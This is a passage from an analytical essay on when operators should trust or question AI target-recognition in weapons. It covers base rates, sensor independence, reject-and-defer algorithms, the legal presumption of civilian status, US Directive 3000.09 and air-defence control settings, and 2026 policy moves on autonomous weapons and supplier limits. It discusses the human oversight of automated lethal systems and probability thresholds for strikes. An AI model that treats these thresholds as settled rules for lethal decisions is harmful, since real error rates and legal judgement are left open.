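Suppose the classifier flags 95 percent of the rocket launchers it examines and wrongly flags 2 percent of other vehicles. If it examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 5,000 are launchers (a base rate of 5 percent), it will flag 4,750 launchers and 1,900 other vehicles. Only 71 percent of its flags are therefore correct, well below the 95 percent detection rate that a manufacturer might advertise.

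Then displaced people start using the roads and traffic rises fivefold, which reduces the base rate to 1 percent. The next 100,000 vehicles include 1,000 launchers. The classifier flags 950 of them, along with 1,980 other vehicles. It is as accurate as before, but a flag is now right only 32 percent of the time.

At a threshold of 0.9, neither flag is enough for a strike. An army that struck every flagged vehicle would do much worse than one that never fired. If a missed launcher counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful strike as 9, never firing at the first 100,000 vehicles does 5,000 units of harm. Striking on every flag misses only 250 launchers but adds 1,900 wrongful strikes, for a total of 17,350 units.

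### When two sensors agree

A second sensor, such as a radar, might detect 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flag 5 percent of other vehicles. It is then 18 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle (90 ÷ 5), which is its likelihood ratio. The classifier's flag gives a 71 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher, or odds of 2.5 to 1. If the radar also flags the vehicle, the odds rise to 45 to 1 (2.5 × 18), or 98 percent, and the operator can strike.

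At the lower base rate, the odds start at about 0.48 to 1 and rise to 8.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.896, just below the threshold of 0.9.

Multiplying the odds by 18 is valid only if the radar's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Suppose the enemy loads civilian trucks with rows of steel pipe as decoys, which look like launch tubes on camera and return a similar radar echo. The radar now flags 45 percent of the vehicles that the classifier wrongly identified as launchers, instead of 5 percent. The radar's agreement then only doubles the odds. At the 5 percent base rate, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher rises from 71 to 83 percent, and the operator should hold fire even though both sensors have identified a launcher.

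The table gives the results for 100,000 vehicles under each policy, counting the cost in missed launchers.

| Base rate | When the army strikes | Launchers struck | Wrongful strikes | Share of strikes that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | 0 | 0 | – | 5,000 |
| 5% | Classifier flags | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% | 17,350 |
| 5% | Both flag, independent errors | 4,275 | 95 | 98% | 1,580 |
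| 5% | Both flag, shared errors | 4,275 | 855 | 83% | 8,420 |
| 1% | Never | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| 1% | Classifier flags | 950 | 1,980 | 32% | 17,870 |
| 1% | Both flag, independent errors | 855 | 99 | 90% | 1,036 |
| 1% | Both flag, shared errors | 855 | 891 | 49% | 8,164 |

An army that fired whenever two sensors with shared weaknesses agreed would do worse than one that never fired. At the 5 percent base rate, agreement justifies a strike only if the radar repeats fewer than a quarter of the classifier's mistakes. To find out whether it does, testers have to show both sensors the same difficult vehicles and count how often they are both wrong about the same one, since separate tests can't measure this.

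An operator who looks at the classifier's own video is also a second sensor, but probably a less independent one than a radar. If the software misclassifies a truck as a launcher from that angle, a person may well make the same mistake.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on radar, treats this as a question of how much evidence to require. The combined likelihood ratio must exceed the cost ratio times the number of other vehicles per launcher. That threshold is 171 (9 × 19) at a 5 percent base rate and 891 (9 × 99) at 1 percent. A classifier flag alone has a likelihood ratio of 47.5 (95 ÷ 2), which meets neither threshold. The two independent sensors together reach 855, enough at 5 percent but not at 1 percent.

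Designers can also demand more evidence by making the classifier stricter. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 70 percent of launchers but wrongly flags only 0.2 percent of other vehicles. At the 5 percent base rate, 95 percent of its flags would be right, which is enough for a strike. But it would miss 1,500 launchers and still make 190 wrongful strikes, for a total cost of 3,210, about twice that of using both sensors. The stricter setting mostly replaces wrongful strikes with missed launchers, whereas an independent sensor reduces wrongful strikes without missing nearly as many launchers.

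### When a check pays

A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* likewise says that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to affect how doctors manage the patient.

In the 1 percent case, the radar can raise the probability from 32 to almost 90 percent, but the operator would hold fire both before and after the check, so the radar is no use on its own. It becomes useful if a third source could supply the small amount of evidence still missing.

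A second check can also be pointless when the threshold for firing is low. Suppose the ship's crew has a threshold of 0.2, and their computer is right about an incoming missile 71 percent of the time. If an equally good second sensor disagrees, the probability that the missile is real falls to 21 percent. That is still above the threshold, so they should fire whatever the sensor shows, and consulting it only wastes time.

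The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the general version for medicine. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes it, they replaced the single threshold for treatment with two. Below the lower one, a doctor should rule out the disease without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. For the radar and a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the calculation gives these limits:

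- below 33 percent, hold fire, because even agreement would leave the probability under 0.9;
- between 33 and about 99 percent, check;
- above about 99 percent, strike, because even disagreement would leave it over 0.9.

This is one way to decide when to trust the machine and when to question it. The range in which a second check is worthwhile is surprisingly wide, and it depends on the quality of both the check and the machine. A poor second sensor narrows the range because fewer of its answers can change the decision.

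Delay also narrows the range in which checking is worthwhile. If half of the launchers would drive away during the check while the other vehicles stayed where they were, checking would be worthwhile only between 50 and about 94 percent. A 71 percent flag is still well inside that range. The operator would not have struck on that flag anyway, so checking loses no launcher that the operator would otherwise have hit. Delay does much more harm when the operator would otherwise have fired at once, as on the ship.

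The check also has to add information that the machine does not have. Running the same program on the same image again adds none. An unanswered IFF query, like the one in Kuwait, adds some, but how much depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. If an enemy missile never answers and one friendly aircraft in twenty fails to, silence multiplies the odds that the target is a missile by 20. If half of friendly aircraft fail to answer, silence only doubles those odds.

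This calculation assumes that operators apply the rule correctly and that the error rates still hold where the weapon is used. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt the first assumption.

### Software that declines or defers

A program can make part of this calculation itself and refuse to classify an object when its confidence is too low. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, who published its best-known form in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes, with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a refusal. If p is the estimated probability that the object is a target, the program should answer "target" when p is above 1 − c, answer "not a target" when p is below c, and refuse in between. If the penalty for a refusal is a fifth of the penalty for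 an error, the program needs more than 80 percent confidence to call something a target.

Chow's two-class rule treats both errors as equally bad, which is hardly right for a weapon. If a wrongful strike is 9 times as bad as a missed target, and a referral to an operator is 0.3 times as bad as a missed target, the program should approve a strike when the probability of a valid target is above about 97 percent, hold fire when it is below 30 percent, and refer everything else. Another method sets two cut-offs on the classifier's ROC curve, which plots its detection rate against its false-alarm rate. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), this method is theoretically equivalent to Chow's rule when the outcomes can be weighted differently, and has performed better on real data.

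The penalty for a refusal can also differ from case to case, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. It is small when the operator is watching one munition but much larger when eleven candidate targets are already waiting, so the program should then refer fewer of the less doubtful cases.

A more serious weakness is that Chow assumed the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that the rule does not work well when the probability estimates contain significant errors. In the rocket-launcher case, a program built for a 5 percent base rate would report 71 percent confidence in a flag that is right only 32 percent of the time. It would correctly refer the truck to the operator, but with a confidence figure more than double the true one.

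Chow's rule also doesn't account for how good the operator is. Algorithms for *learning to defer* are designed to correct this by estimating, for each case, whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right, and assigning the decision accordingly. Most treat a person's reliability as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning.

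A drop of that size could matter to the launcher decision. Suppose a human analyst replaces the radar, recognises 90 percent of launchers, and makes mistakes independently of the classifier. Suppose also that the analyst wrongly confirms other vehicles as often as the radiologists wrongly suspected healthy patients. In the early morning, the analyst's agreement would raise the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher from 71 to 93 percent, which is enough to justify a strike. By late morning, agreement would raise it to only 89 percent, which is not enough, although the screen would show the same two agreeing opinions.

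Mou and colleagues' algorithm tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and defers to the expert less when accuracy declines. It consistently outperformed standard methods on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts in these tests were simulated. A military would have trouble supplying the feedback it needs. The algorithm learns about the expert only from cases it has deferred, and somebody has to find out afterwards whether the expert was right. A hospital can often do that with a later biopsy. After a strike, the wreckage may be behind enemy lines, and if the analyst rejected a real launcher, it may have driven away.

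*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the machine ask the expert for information and use it to make a better prediction, rather than hand over the decision. In the paper's example, the right answer depends on two yes-or-no facts, one available only to the machine and the other only to the expert. Accuracy is 50 percent whichever of them decides, but a system that combined the two facts would be right every time. Under the paper's rule, a machine that can ask only a limited number of questions should ask them where the answers are expected to reduce its errors most.

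For the truck, this suggests asking the operator whether people are on foot beside it, or whether other units have reported launchers on that road, and combining the answer with the classifier's estimate. That would make better use of the operator than an "approve" button. But the method leaves the final prediction to software, so a military that wants a person to make the decision would have to give the combined estimate back to the operator.

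### Whether anyone can put a price on lives

The formula doesn't require putting a price on a human life, which many people will call immoral or meaningless. It uses only a ratio, how many times worse a wrongful strike is than a missed launcher, and people who disagree widely about the ratio can often agree about the strike. At the 5 percent base rate, anyone who thinks a wrongful strike is more than 2.5 times as bad as a missed launcher should reject a flag from the classifier alone. Anyone who thinks it is less than 45 times as bad should accept the agreement of two independent sensors. An officer who puts the ratio at 5 and one who puts it at 40 should make the same choice in both cases.

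The ratio can also represent very strict views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses theories that permit killing an innocent person only to save 1,000 or more. If each missed launcher would lead to one death, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1 and the threshold would be 99.9 percent, which the two sensors cannot reach.

A better objection to this kind of balancing, which Haque (2012) makes in *Killing in the Fog of War*, is that it would sometimes permit soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians. Under the formula, if letting a suspected insurgent leader escape is four times as bad as killing a civilian, the threshold is 20 percent, and the soldier may shoot someone who is 80 percent likely to be a civilian. Haque would require the soldier to reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, whatever the military advantage. Above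 that minimum, Haque makes the required certainty depend on how bad each kind of error would be, with extra weight against killing because it is worse than letting die. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, sets the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, roughly anything over 50 percent, and rejects Haque's extra weight as double-counting.

A minimum is easy to add to the calculation. The operator strikes only if p exceeds both the minimum and the cost threshold. This would change nothing for the rocket launcher, because 0.9 is already higher than the minimum. But the ship's crew would have to hold fire at an aircraft they thought 40 percent likely to be attacking them. That would protect airliners at some risk to the crew, which I think is both the purpose of Haque's view and a real drawback of it.

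Probability also does not capture how much evidence there is. If nine in ten vehicles on a certain road are military, a truck that nobody has looked at has a p of 0.9, which puts it right at the formula's threshold on the base rate alone. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) summarises Haque's later work as requiring evidence weighty enough to support a belief at all. That requirement seems right for weapons, and a military could meet it by insisting that some sensor has positively identified the individual vehicle.

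Some philosophers also doubt that expected loss is the right measure. They think an operator who strikes with almost no evidence and happens to hit a launcher has still acted recklessly, even though no loss is recorded in the calculation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar complaint about a classifier that is right by luck.

### Proportionality is a separate question

The threshold applies to distinction, not proportionality. The operator may be 98 percent sure that a truck is a launcher and still have to hold fire because it is parked beside a clinic.

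Adding the harm at the clinic to the formula would not reproduce the legal test. If every strike also causes expected civilian harm H, the threshold becomes (W + H) ÷ (W + M). With W at 9 and M at 1, an H of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, and an H of 1 rules out the strike altogether. But the law forbids civilian harm that is *excessive* relative to the military advantage, not all harm that exceeds it, and nobody has defined how to convert one into the other. Schmitt and Schauss report that some delegates who negotiated the rule in the 1970s objected that it compared values with no common measure.

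To judge proportionality, a commander still has to estimate how likely the missile is to miss, or how likely people are to be inside the clinic. It makes sense to apply the threshold first and rule out any strike that fails it. A strike that passes still needs a judgement about the people nearby.

### The legal rule on doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the delegates who drafted Article 50 debated clearer wording but left the required level of certainty open.

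Taken literally, the rule on doubt would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, and even two agreeing sensors leave a 2 percent chance of error. Armed forces have never fought that way, and states have adopted looser standards. Schmitt's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) lists several. The British manual protects people in cases of "substantial doubt", American rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" about a target, and US policy on counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty". *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Radončić and Stanley-Ryan, Articles of War, 2025) quotes another state's view that is very close to the cost rule. That state holds that any doubt remaining after all feasible precautions should be weighed against the consequences of not attacking.

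Schmitt and Schauss write the rule as an inequality. As far as target identification is concerned, an attack is lawful when the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. These probabilities depend on the chance that the target is correctly identified, the chance that the strike destroys it, and how closely its destruction is connected to the intended effect. If the strike is equally likely to destroy the object whatever it is, and destroying a real target is certain to bring the intended effect, the inequality reduces to p > W ÷ (W + M), where p is the probability that the target is correctly identified, W is the value of the unintended harm, and M is the value of the intended effect.

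The threshold also depends on the attack's intended effect. If the enemy can replace a launcher so quickly that destroying it brings only half of the expected advantage, the threshold at a cost ratio of 9 to 1 rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, because nobody can measure these values precisely, and they decline to name a number. Schmitt also argues against any fixed threshold, because the acceptable uncertainty should grow with the value of the target. Similarly, the 2023 revision of the US manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but lets them attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

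The law is stricter than the calculation in one respect. Above 99 percent, a radar check has no value under the formula because the result would not change the decision. But if the radar is available and there is time, the duty of precautions probably requires attackers to use it. Checking takes little effort and protects against an error in the 99 percent figure.

### Every fixed rule implies a threshold

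The usual reply to people who refuse to name a number is that their rule contains one anyway. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows why this is hard to avoid. Someone who thinks a kind of act is always wrong must still say what to do when an act is only probably of that kind. Banning the act at any probability would forbid almost everything, and banning it only when certain would mean the ban never applies, so the rule needs a probability threshold somewhere in between.

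"Reasonable certainty" also implies a threshold. If operators strike at 98 percent and hold fire at 71, the threshold is somewhere between the two, even if no one has written it down. A threshold of 95 percent implies that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, and one of 99 percent implies that it is 99 times as bad. If Lavender's marks in Gaza were right about 90 percent of the time, as officers reported, approving them almost automatically made sense only if a wrongful attack was at most nine times as bad as leaving a militant alone.

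This reply shows that a consistent rule can be described as a threshold, but it doesn't show that someone should set the rule by weighing consequences. A rule that requires visual identification may also treat two equally probable targets differently. And if the standard varies with the situation, as Schmitt wants, there is no single threshold to publish.

The risk of a wrongful strike accumulates when operators use a fixed threshold repeatedly. At the 5 percent base rate, each strike on which two independent sensors agree has about a 2 percent chance of being wrongful. After 32 such strikes, the chance that at least one was wrongful exceeds 50 percent. A commander who would never order an operation with a 50 percent chance of hitting civilians may therefore approve one by approving each strike separately. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers a fixed standard like the "beyond reasonable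 doubt" of criminal trials, finds that it faces insurmountable objections, and turns to decision theory instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Aboodi, Borer and Enoch with one proposed fix, which is to apply the limit to the risk each person faces instead of the total. Each driver would then be exposed to an acceptable risk, however many drivers there were. Huemer replies that under this rule it would be better to expose a great many people to risks just below the limit, even if that made it certain that someone would die, than to expose one person to a risk just above it. Using expected cost avoids the inconsistency because it adds the risks together, so 32 strikes with a 2 percent risk each count as 0.64 wrongful strikes, whether a commander approves them one at a time or all at once.

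## How military doctrine draws the line

Armed forces have policies on how to design, test and approve weapons, which mostly establish who is responsible. They also have settings that commanders change during an operation. These come much closer to defining when an operator should doubt the machine, though armed forces rarely write a probability such as 0.9 into an order.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

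The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can satisfy that rule even if the people using it exercise very little judgment. A separate paragraph on use requires them to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive does not define either quoted phrase.

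It is more specific about preparation. The display must show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The armed services must certify that operators are trained, and must keep that training up to date so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Once a weapon is in service, its owners must watch for changes in the surroundings or the incoming data that could make it fail.

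An operator with all this preparation would be much better off than the one who had ten seconds to approve a strike on a truck. But the directive contains no rule about which outputs to refuse or how carefully to check one before accepting it. Those rules have to come from each weapon's procedures, most of which are not public.

The directive does acknowledge that caution has drawbacks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking. This is the reasoning behind the cost threshold, but the directive sets no threshold itself. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing research that includes setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

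Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive as stating that a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive doesn't use that phrase, and it expressly covers weapons that select and attack targets with no further input. The official also places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", but this doesn't help the operator avoid mistakes.

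### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before it enters service. In the first review, they check the design and test plans, including how the weapon will account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they need evidence that the training, procedures and display allow appropriate human judgment, that the weapon works in realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures requires a new review.

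Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

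The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons.

The exemption for defending bases is reasonable for a gun that has only seconds to stop a missile, but it depends on how urgent the threat is, not on how well the weapon has performed. The Patriot would probably qualify, even though its crews killed three allied airmen in 2003.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver covers only the review, so the rules on human judgment and testing would still apply. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the review to particular weapons, so it is unclear how often anyone has used the waiver.

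The full review may have gone unused for about a decade. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered it, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps developers kept a person in the process partly to avoid it, in which case the requirement still influenced design. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that these turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

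### What other governments have published

British policy also lets the level of human control vary with the context and the system, but the Ministry of Defence calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". Christian Enemark quotes this position in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to a parliamentary committee. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns such principles into duties for the people who develop, buy and manage the software. For example, defence organisations have to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of their projects.

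NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off.

China and Russia have set out their positions mostly at the UN talks. China has proposed banning a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To fall into that class, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started, and very few real weapons would fit the description. Russia would let each state decide what form human control takes. Neither country appears to have published the orders its crews follow, so outsiders can't tell how those crews treat a doubtful target.

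Israel has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 either, but its military has described one relevant rule in answering reports about Lavender.

| Policy | Who is responsible | When to question the machine |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders, operators and the officials who approve weapons | Not stated; left to training and each weapon's procedures |
| UK JSP 936 | Named senior officers and project teams | Mainly during development and testing |
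| NATO principles | People, under the principle of responsibility | When a system behaves in unintended ways |
| Chinese and Russian UN papers | People or the state, in general terms | No public rule for operators |
| Israeli statements on targeting | Analysts and commanders | Always: analysts must verify each target independently |

Israel's rule is the only one in the table that requires a person to question every output, but the public statements do not specify how much checking counts as verification.

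### Settings that already grade trust

Air-defence crews have much more precise instructions. In American and NATO practice, a commander sets a *weapon control status*, which specifies what crews should do about aircraft they cannot identify.

| Status | Crews may fire at | An unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | They may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what they have identified as hostile | They hold fire |
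| Weapons hold | Only what threatens them, or what a superior orders them to attack | They hold fire unless it attacks |

The right weapons control status depends heavily on how many enemy and friendly aircraft are in the area. Suppose enemy aircraft never answer an identification (IFF) query and one friendly aircraft in twenty fails to. With 10 enemy and 20 friendly aircraft, 11 will stay silent, 10 of them hostile. With 2 enemy and 400 friendly aircraft, 22 will stay silent, only 2 of them hostile. The equipment works equally well in both cases, but "weapons free" might be defensible in the first and would be disastrous in the second.

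The area air defence commander normally sets the status and can delegate that power to regional commanders. Commanders further down may usually make it stricter for their own units but may not loosen it. A battery commander who notices airliners overhead can therefore tell the crew to trust the system less, but needs a superior's permission to let them trust it more. This is sensible for a weapon that mistakes civilians for targets, because the person nearest the problem can act on it at once.

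Other controls work alongside the status. Patriot crews have generally used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to respond, and semi-automatic mode against aircraft, which are more likely to be friendly. Standing orders normally determine the mode, although the switch is at the crew's console. For much the same reasons, commanders also tend to delegate authority over ballistic missile engagements further down the chain of command than authority over aircraft engagements.

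Identification criteria specify the evidence a crew needs to identify an aircraft. The evidence may be positive, such as a visual sighting or an electronic reply, or procedural, such as flight in an agreed corridor at an agreed height. These criteria come closest to the list of warning signs that would help an operator with ten seconds to decide, because a crew can apply them without understanding the software. If the screen labels an aircraft "hostile" but it is flying in a safe corridor, the crew has a reason to doubt the label.

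Rules of engagement add legal and political limits. Under American rules, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members on identification alone. Otherwise they generally must see a hostile act or a demonstrated intention to commit one. The first standard requires more accurate recognition software, because once the software has labelled an object as part of the hostile force, the object's behaviour does not have to confirm the label.

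Crews may defend themselves under any of these settings, so the restraint depends on the computer classifying threats correctly. If it classifies a friendly jet as a missile heading for the battery, the rule for self-defence applies and "weapons hold" no longer restrains the crew, as happened with the Tornado.

### What changed for Patriot crews

After the Tornado shootdown, according to Scharre's *Army of None*, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, so a person had to make them ready before they could fire. This restored a human decision to the process, but it didn't save Lieutenant White. If Scharre's account of that shot is right, ready launchers and automatic mode were each safe enough alone but not together, and the officer's order changed more than the officer probably intended.

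The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators a larger role, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. The Army studied crew training and began to revise it. In 2017, Hawley still doubted that the Army had solved the problem. The software's current criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far the Army has narrowed them.

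A commander can change a mode in a minute, but teaching a crew when the computer is likely to be wrong takes far longer, and the unit loses that knowledge when the soldiers move to another post.

### How blame shapes reliance

An operator's decision also depends on what will happen to them afterwards. Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

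One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the plant sent a valve the command to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame. Enemark makes a similar point about weapons, objecting to a "predesignated scapegoat" who could neither understand the software nor step in.

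In its account of the Vincennes, the Navy cleared the Aegis system and attributed the errors to the crew, which fits Elish's description. The captain's treatment fits it less well, because he was not court-martialled and later received a medal for his service in command. Elish's argument rests on a few such cases, so it shows that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does.

The effect on reliance is easier to work out. In the rocket-launcher example, the commander's cost ratio of 9 to 1 meant striking only above 90 percent. Operators who care about their own careers will put their own penalties into the same formula. If w is the penalty for a wrongful strike and m the penalty for letting a launcher escape, their threshold is

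w ÷ (w + m)

If the penalties for a wrongful strike and for overruling a correct recommendation are equal, the threshold for striking is 50 percent, and the operator will strike on a classifier's flag that is right only 71 percent of the time. If the army excuses any strike the machine recommended but punishes anyone who overrules a correct recommendation, the threshold is zero and the operator will approve everything.

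Holding operators responsible for wrongful strikes is therefore not enough to make them careful, because their choices also depend on how that penalty compares with the penalty for failing to fire. Punishing only wrongful strikes would create the opposite problem, because the safest career choice would be never to fire, even as missiles approached the ship. Few operators are this calculating, but one who is unsure and short of time may well choose whichever mistake is easier to explain to a superior, and following the system is usually easier to explain than acting on a feeling.

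Armed forces could judge operators by whether they made the required checks and acted reasonably on the results, whatever the outcome. Civil aviation does something similar. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes have had some protection from penalties, which encourages them to report near misses that nobody else would notice.

### A new version of the directive

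President Trump's order on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026), gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The directive's 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident in an allied country, so that the ally would expel American forces. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including any caused by the recommendations of decision-support software.

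Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo calling for faster adoption of AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. Later evidence makes this doubtful. In June the president ordered the directive updated rather than replaced, which suggests it still contained the requirement, and in July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described the requirement as already established there. The memo may have shifted priorities without changing the formal standard, but that shift could still affect how seriously people take the standard.

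The pressure to field weapons faster has continued. In November Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons would probably be exempt from the senior review anyway, if people supervised them and they only defended a base against drones.

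### The dispute over what counts as a weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Officials still apply the term mainly to drones and munitions. CSIS wants it to also cover the software that directs them, if that software can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Otherwise, it argues, the software that makes the lethal decision would not be subject to the rules on testing and accountability.

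Under this definition, reviewers would have to test a distant classifier as well as the launcher that acts on its output. Tan favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. There is some reason for restraint, because CSIS would extend the directive to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could be a great deal of software in a large military network.

The proposal would also leave out some of the most worrying uses. If a person approves every target, the combination still counts as semi-autonomous, because the directive allows software to find, identify and prioritise targets as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. Even under the wider definition, a program like Lavender would avoid the senior review, because an officer's approval can count as selecting the target even if it takes only 20 seconds.

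### Congress and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what that standard requires, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The bill would also make the existing review process law, ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

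The repository may be the most useful part for deciding when to trust a machine. A record of near misses would begin to supply error rates, which can't be worked out from famous disasters, and crews might learn from it which situations lead a particular system to make mistakes. Its value would depend on honest reporting, which in turn depends on how the people who report are treated.

The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and did not aim to slow the adoption of these weapons. The Pentagon's budget request also proposes a two-thirds cut to the office that would have to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress had not finished the defence bill in early December, so these provisions were not yet law and could still change.

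Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will set up its own component. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

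The memo describes the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed forces quickly and at scale, but the command could also end up deciding how operators learn to use them. The Senate committee's draft proposes a similar command responsible for joint training and doctrine. If the memo's command takes on that work, it could give drone operators the kind of doctrine air-defence crews already have, including a status that a local commander may tighten but not loosen.

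### Limits set by a supplier

The company that makes the software can also try to set limits on its use. Anthropic, Claude's developer, refused to let the military use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Human Rights Watch reports that on 27 February 2026 Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and Claude was among the tools that supported American planners.

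Anthropic's refusal to allow one category of use would have kept Claude out of some weapons. It did not cover decision support, such as giving an analyst information about a building in Iran. That work still required rules on how people should treat Claude's output, including when to question it.

Both sides have fair arguments. A developer has usually tested its model more thoroughly than any customer and may know that it is too unreliable for a weapon. But the military will be reluctant to wait for the developer's permission in the middle of a war. An elected government is accountable for how its forces fight in a way that a company is not, and a commander who depends on software needs to know that nobody will switch it off.

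NSPM-11 strongly favors the government. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with external regulators.

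The rule on modifications could help operators, because someone who has learned how one version of a program goes wrong can be misled when the supplier replaces it without telling them. But the memorandum requires only that the government know about and approve a change. Operators would benefit only if somebody also told them about it and gave them time to practise with the new version.

### Whether anyone can check a flexible standard

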